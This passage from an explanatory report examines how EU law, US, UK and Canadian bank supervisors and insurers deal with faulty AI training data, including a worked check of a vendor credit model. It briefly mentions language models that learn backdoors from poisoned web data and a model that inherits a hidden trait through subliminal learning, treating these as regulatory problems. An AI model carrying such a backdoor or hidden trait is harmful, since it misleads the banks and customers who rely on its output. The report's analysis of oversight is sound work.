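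These rules suit a fault like the XZ backdoor, which a manufacturer can find with a component list and remove with an update. The law doesn't require manufacturers to list their training data, so a manufacturer could comply without being able to tell which of its models were trained on data from a poisoned website.

The two laws also cover different faults. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker can exploit. That includes a backdoor in a language model but not the recruitment filter's bias against women, which would breach the AI Act if the provider had done nothing about it.

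Where both laws apply, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's own in Article 15, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. This doesn't cover accuracy or data quality. Davenport points out that the AI Act applies in some cases where the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't, so his group couldn't rely on the Cyber Resilience Act's standards alone.

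Neither law has a special procedure for a vulnerability that comes from training data. If a company discovers that its model learned a backdoor during pretraining, it may at first have to rely on blocking dangerous commands, because retraining is slow and unlearning is unreliable. Under the AI Act, a provider whose high-risk system doesn't comply must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. If blocking commands isn't enough to comply, the company may have to take the system out of use until it has a new model.

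Retraining a model to repair it can change its other answers, so it could count as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment. The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider planned the changes in its original assessment, much like the FDA's change control plans for medical devices. Few companies would have planned the changes needed after an unexpected attack, so the exception would rarely apply to them.

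### Can anyone judge data without the model?

Article 10 is based on the assumption that data have qualities of their own that a provider can check, and the standards bodies are working on the same assumption. The draft described in *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, defines ways to measure how representative, relevant, complete and correct a data set is. ETSI has published 18 such measures. Markovic (2026) reports in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* that tests on real data sets found gender bias and privacy risks.

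The recruitment filter shows why this is worth doing. Its accuracy was perfect, and only asking about the labels could reveal the problem. Poor performance alone isn't enough to identify the cause either. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that unwanted changes in a model's output can come from the model, its inputs or its training data.

Some people in industry would rather judge the finished system, as the speaker from Collins Aerospace proposed for aviation. Equality regulators have already done something similar. Napolitano reports that Dutch and French bodies found Facebook's delivery of job adverts discriminatory after an investigation revealed a large gender gap in who saw them. This evidence from the system's output was enough without an audit of the training data.

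Research also gives reasons to doubt that a data set has one fixed level of quality. Subliminal learning is the hardest case for Article 10, because the quality of the data depends on which model learns from it. The owl-loving model's lists of numbers contained no errors and would probably have been safe for an unrelated model, but not for a copy of the same original model.

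## Bank supervisors and model risk, from 2011 to 2026

The EU's rules on training data won't apply until December 2027, but US bank supervisors have advised banks on the same subject for decades. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published the fuller *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, often known by its reference number, SR 11-7. Model risk is the harm that can result from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. In April 2026 the agencies replaced this guidance with a shorter, looser text that leaves out generative AI.

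### Why banks had rules so early

Banks use models to decide whom to lend to, what their investments are worth and how much capital to hold against losses. Supervisors had a direct interest in how banks calculated their capital needs, because capital rules let some large banks use their own models to do it. A bank whose model underestimated its losses could hold too little capital, and people might not notice until the losses occurred. The capital rules therefore already required these banks to validate their models.

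Banking also has an advantage over many other fields, because banks can compare most of their predictions with what happened. A borrower repays or defaults, and a trading desk knows its profit or loss every evening. Hospitals, by contrast, can disagree about which patients had sepsis.

The 2008 financial crisis added urgency. According to the American Banker column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, banks had relied on complex models that underestimated how many investments would lose value together in a crisis, and too few people inside the banks had challenged the models.

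### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and OCC defined a model as any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. The definition covers trained models, such as one that learns from past loans which borrowers are likely to default, and formulas that involve no training. The agencies recognized that even a sound model can do harm if a bank uses it for customers or markets it wasn't built for.

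One of the three parts of validation was a review of conceptual soundness, in which validators examined the model's design and the evidence for it, including the data. The agencies called the development data "of critical importance" and asked for a "rigorous assessment of data quality and relevance". Developers had to justify any proxy, meaning data that stand in for what they want to measure. The recruitment filter's "hired" label, for example, was a proxy for "suitable". Validators also had to check that the data were reasonably representative of the bank's customers or market. Much of Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted 13 years later, deals with the same issues.

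After a model went into use, banks had to keep checking that the incoming data were accurate and complete, which might have exposed the payments system's switch from dollars to euros. They also had to track overrides, the cases in which staff ignore the model's output. If staff often overrule a model, or get better results when they do, the model probably needs revising.

Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. Suppose a model estimates that a trading desk will lose more than $1 million on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, the desk should have about 2.5 such losses. If it has eight, the model is suspect. When the days are independent, the probability that a correct model would do that badly is:

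P(8 or more) = 1 − Σ C(250, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.004, summing over *k* from 0 to 7

Losses on different days may not be independent, because bad days tend to come together in a crisis. The agencies therefore also advised banks to check whether large losses cluster.

All of this needed what the agencies called "effective challenge", which meant criticism from people with the skill to find a model's faults, a reason to look for them and enough influence to get them fixed. Validators generally should not have built the model or stand to gain from its approval. The agencies did not want banks to rely on complaints from a model's users, because people seldom challenge a result that benefits them. A loan officer who earns a bonus for each new loan has little reason to question a model that approves too many.

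Independence doesn't help if the validators use the same faulty data, for example by testing the fraud model on the clerk's labels.

### What changed in April 2026

The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and also supervises banks, issued the new guidance on April 17, 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that banks had complained of examiners applying the old text more rigidly than its authors intended, especially at small banks. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* gives the full new version, which differs from the old one in several ways:

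| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that applies certain theories | Only complex methods, excluding simple arithmetic and most rule-based software |
| Development data | Rigorous assessment of quality and relevance, and a check that the data represent the bank's customers or market | Testing "may include" a critical assessment of quality and relevance |
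| Review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Validators | Generally people who did not build or use the model | People independent enough to be objective |
| Models from vendors | Banks should have a plan in case the model becomes unavailable | No mention of such a plan |
| Generative AI | Did not yet exist in its present form | Excluded |

Data quality still matters in the new text, where poor inputs and gaps in the data add to a model's inherent risk. Validators should still review how developers selected the data, and monitoring should account for changes in the data's relevance. But the agencies no longer mention whether the data are representative, and they dropped the advice on proxies. A bank could reasonably treat representativeness as part of relevance, but it could also overlook representativeness, as the developers of the X-ray models did.

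The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. They add that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says instead that non-compliance "alone" will not result in criticism. The difference is probably small, because a footnote in the guidance lets all three agencies act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

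Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that banks now have considerable freedom to design their own controls. The two texts give no basis for predicting whether that will lead to more bad models, since neither cites any measurement of how many faulty models validation catches.

### Rule-based software and the new definition

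The new definition excludes "deterministic rule-based processes and software" that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. This roughly separates conventional software from trained models, though the definition still covers some hand-written programs, such as a complex formula for pricing investments.

A lender might reject any applicant who spends more than 40% of their income on debt. If a manager chose 40% as policy, the rule is outside the guidance. If an analyst derived the figure from past defaults, it rests on statistical theory, and only the guidance's requirement that a model be "complex" might exclude the rule. The code is the same in both cases, but the source of the number determines what a reviewer should examine. A reviewer can compare the manager's rule with the written policy, but has to check the analyst's figure against the loans behind it.

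Banks still have to manage rule-based software as part of their technology and operational risks, so its exclusion from the guidance doesn't show that supervisors consider it safer. In 2011 the agencies warned that homemade spreadsheets and databases were "particularly prone to model risk", yet simple spreadsheet arithmetic is now outside the guidance.

### Should the guidance cover generative AI?

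The agencies excluded generative AI, and agentic AI that can take actions by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other trained models remain covered. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) interprets the exclusion as a sign that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical while the technology is changing quickly.

There are also good technical reasons for the exclusion. The guidance covers methods that produce quantitative estimates, and a chatbot's summary of a customer's complaint isn't a quantitative estimate. No later event will show whether the summary was right, so the bank can't check it against outcomes as it usually would. The vendor may also replace the underlying model a few weeks after the bank finishes validating it. Even the critical column in American Banker says that rigidly applying the old guidance to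 language models was slowing careful projects.

The column criticizes the agencies for removing a framework that didn't fit and not replacing it. It warns particularly about agents that work in a chain, where one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. It also cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had mature arrangements for governing them.

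The exclusion also leads to odd results. A bank could estimate a borrower's chance of default with a conventional statistical model or by giving the application to a language model. Both produce a number that the bank can compare with later defaults, but the guidance covers only the statistical model. The bank is less likely to see the language model's training data, which may include poisoned documents from the web.

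Although the guidance excludes these models, the agencies still expect each bank to use its own risk management to determine what controls the models need. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools for checking that such systems operate safely.

### What supervisors did next

In April the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that the agencies would "in the near future" issue a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI. They do not appear to have done so by early December.

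State regulators moved sooner. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that they supervise about 79% of US banks and that in September their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk levels that examiners may use. A bank that says it uses no AI may still have to produce lists of its software and vendors and records of recent system changes, according to *Exam Prep* (PYMNTS, 2026). A vendor could have added AI in a routine update without the bank noticing, and examiners can't ask about a model's training data until someone knows the model exists.

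*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three leading US federal regulators were also asking whether banks used Chinese AI and could control increasingly autonomous systems. These questions concern cyberattacks and loss of control more than faulty data. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wanted regulators to go further and drop recent policies that make it harder to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

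On November 4 the OCC published a framework for its own examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The agency now uses "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots.

In a footnote, the OCC discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that "a human", whom it doesn't name, reviewed, edited and approved it. James M. Gallagher, the OCC's chief national bank examiner, signed the bulletin that introduced the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework is a resource for examiners and creates no new expectations for banks, though banks will read it to find out what examiners may ask.

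It is mainly about the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes its 16 components. Three of them bear on training data:

- **Data governance** may cover the quality, origin and representativeness of data, including new data that the system creates through its outputs, logs and user feedback.
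- **Model risk management** principles "may be instructive", but banks may adapt them to systems that change often, give varying answers or come from another company.
- **Testing** may be more or less rigorous depending on how much the use matters.

Representativeness therefore returned for generative AI seven months after it disappeared from the guidance for other models. The wording is weak, since nearly everything in the framework is something a bank "may" do.

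Under the framework, risk also depends on the consequences of a failure and how much a person supervises the system, whatever technology is inside. In one of the OCC's examples, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. By this test, the CrowdStrike sensor's access to the core of Windows would matter more than the fact that the faulty component wasn't a trained model. The test helps an examiner decide how closely to look at a system, but to decide what to look at, the examiner still needs to know whether a number came from a policy or from past loans.

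### Britain and Canada

Charles River Associates (2026) describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published its model risk principles, SS1/23, in 2023 and applied them from May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The principles define a model in terms that resemble the broad American definition of 2011. The regulator also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect their decisions, even when those methods don't count as models.

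Canada's banking supervisor published the final version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. The guideline applies to insurers as well as banks, and it explicitly counts AI and machine-learning methods as models. The United States, by contrast, narrowed its definition of a model, while Britain allowed for the same controls to be applied to some rule-based software.

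### Checking a credit model without its training data

Suppose a bank buys a model that estimates each applicant's probability of defaulting within a year, and the vendor refuses to disclose the training data. Under the 2011 guidance, the bank should have obtained information about the data and assessed how well the data represented its own situation. The Federal Reserve now acknowledges that a bank may not receive a vendor's data, but still considers it sound practice to understand the "development data". The agencies do not explain how a bank can do this without receiving the data.

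The bank can start with questions the vendor can answer without handing over records. Which years and countries did the loans come from? Did a default mean a payment 30 or 90 days late? Did the data include self-employed borrowers?

If the vendor won't answer, the bank has to test the model from outside. For such cases, the 2011 guidance recommended relying more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. In a sensitivity analysis, the bank could change only the postcode on an application. If the estimated probability of default jumps from 4% to 9%, the model depends heavily on where people live, which may be a shortcut and may lead to illegal discrimination. For benchmarking, the bank could compare the model's estimates with those of its old model. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems, because both models may have learned from the same credit records and picked up the same errors.

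The bank then runs the model on 2,000 of its own past loans:

| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,600 | 80 | 62 |
| Self-employed | 400 | 20 | 40 |
| All | 2,000 | 100 | 102 |

The total looks excellent, but only because two errors almost cancel out. The model predicted an average default rate of 5% for the self-employed. If that were right and the defaults were independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the number would typically vary by chance, would be at most:

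√(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4

The number of defaults would then normally fall within two standard deviations of 20, between about 11 and 29. Forty is far outside that range. The vendor may have trained the model on few self-employed borrowers, or on borrowers in a different line of work. Even without knowing the cause, the bank can stop using the model for the self-employed or double the estimates for them, an adjustment bankers call an overlay.

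This test worked because somebody thought to separate the self-employed. It also has weaknesses that the bank could resolve only with access to the training data. If the vendor bought its data from a credit bureau, the bank's own 2,000 loans may have been among the training examples, and the model could perform worse in practice than the table shows. Loans made after the vendor finished the model would give a cleaner test, but the bank would have to wait a year for the results. It could use missed payments in the first few months as an early warning.

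The past loans also include only people whom the bank approved, so they provide little information about applicants it used to reject. If the vendor's data and the bank's loans both come from years of steady growth, the model could pass every test and still fail in the next recession. The agencies warned in 2011 that validation matters most in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic.

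A better contract would help more than any of these tests. The bank could insist on a description of the data, or on the right to have an independent reviewer inspect them in confidence, though a small bank may lack the bargaining power to do so. Federal agencies have proposed new guidance on managing the risks of outside suppliers, and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) gave the public more time to comment.

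### What insurers have done

Vendors' contracts often limit what a bank can recover. According to the column in American Banker, the usual limit is 12 months of fees. If the bank pays $200,000 a year for its credit model and loses $20,000 on each of the 20 unexpected defaults, it loses $400,000 in total and can recover at most $200,000 from the vendor.

Insurance may not cover other kinds of AI failure either. On January 1, 2026, Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies. These policies cover claims by other people for injuries, property damage and some other harms, such as defamation. They would not have covered the bank's bad loans anyway, and its credit model isn't generative. The exclusion would matter more if the bank's chatbot falsely accused a customer.

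The clauses are optional, so they don't show how many insurers use them. They do show that insurers wanted a way to avoid this risk. One plausible reason is that insurers set prices from past claims, and there are few for generative AI. Another is that one widely used model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once, as CrowdStrike's file did. The column cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But the starting number must have been tiny, and the figure doesn't show how many cases involved faulty training data.

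Insurers also use AI themselves, for example to set prices and assess claims, and their supervisors have started to examine it. Twelve US states have been testing a set of questions about insurers' AI since March 2026, according to the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. Some states used the questions in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them out separately. The NAIC intended to publish a revised version for comment in September.
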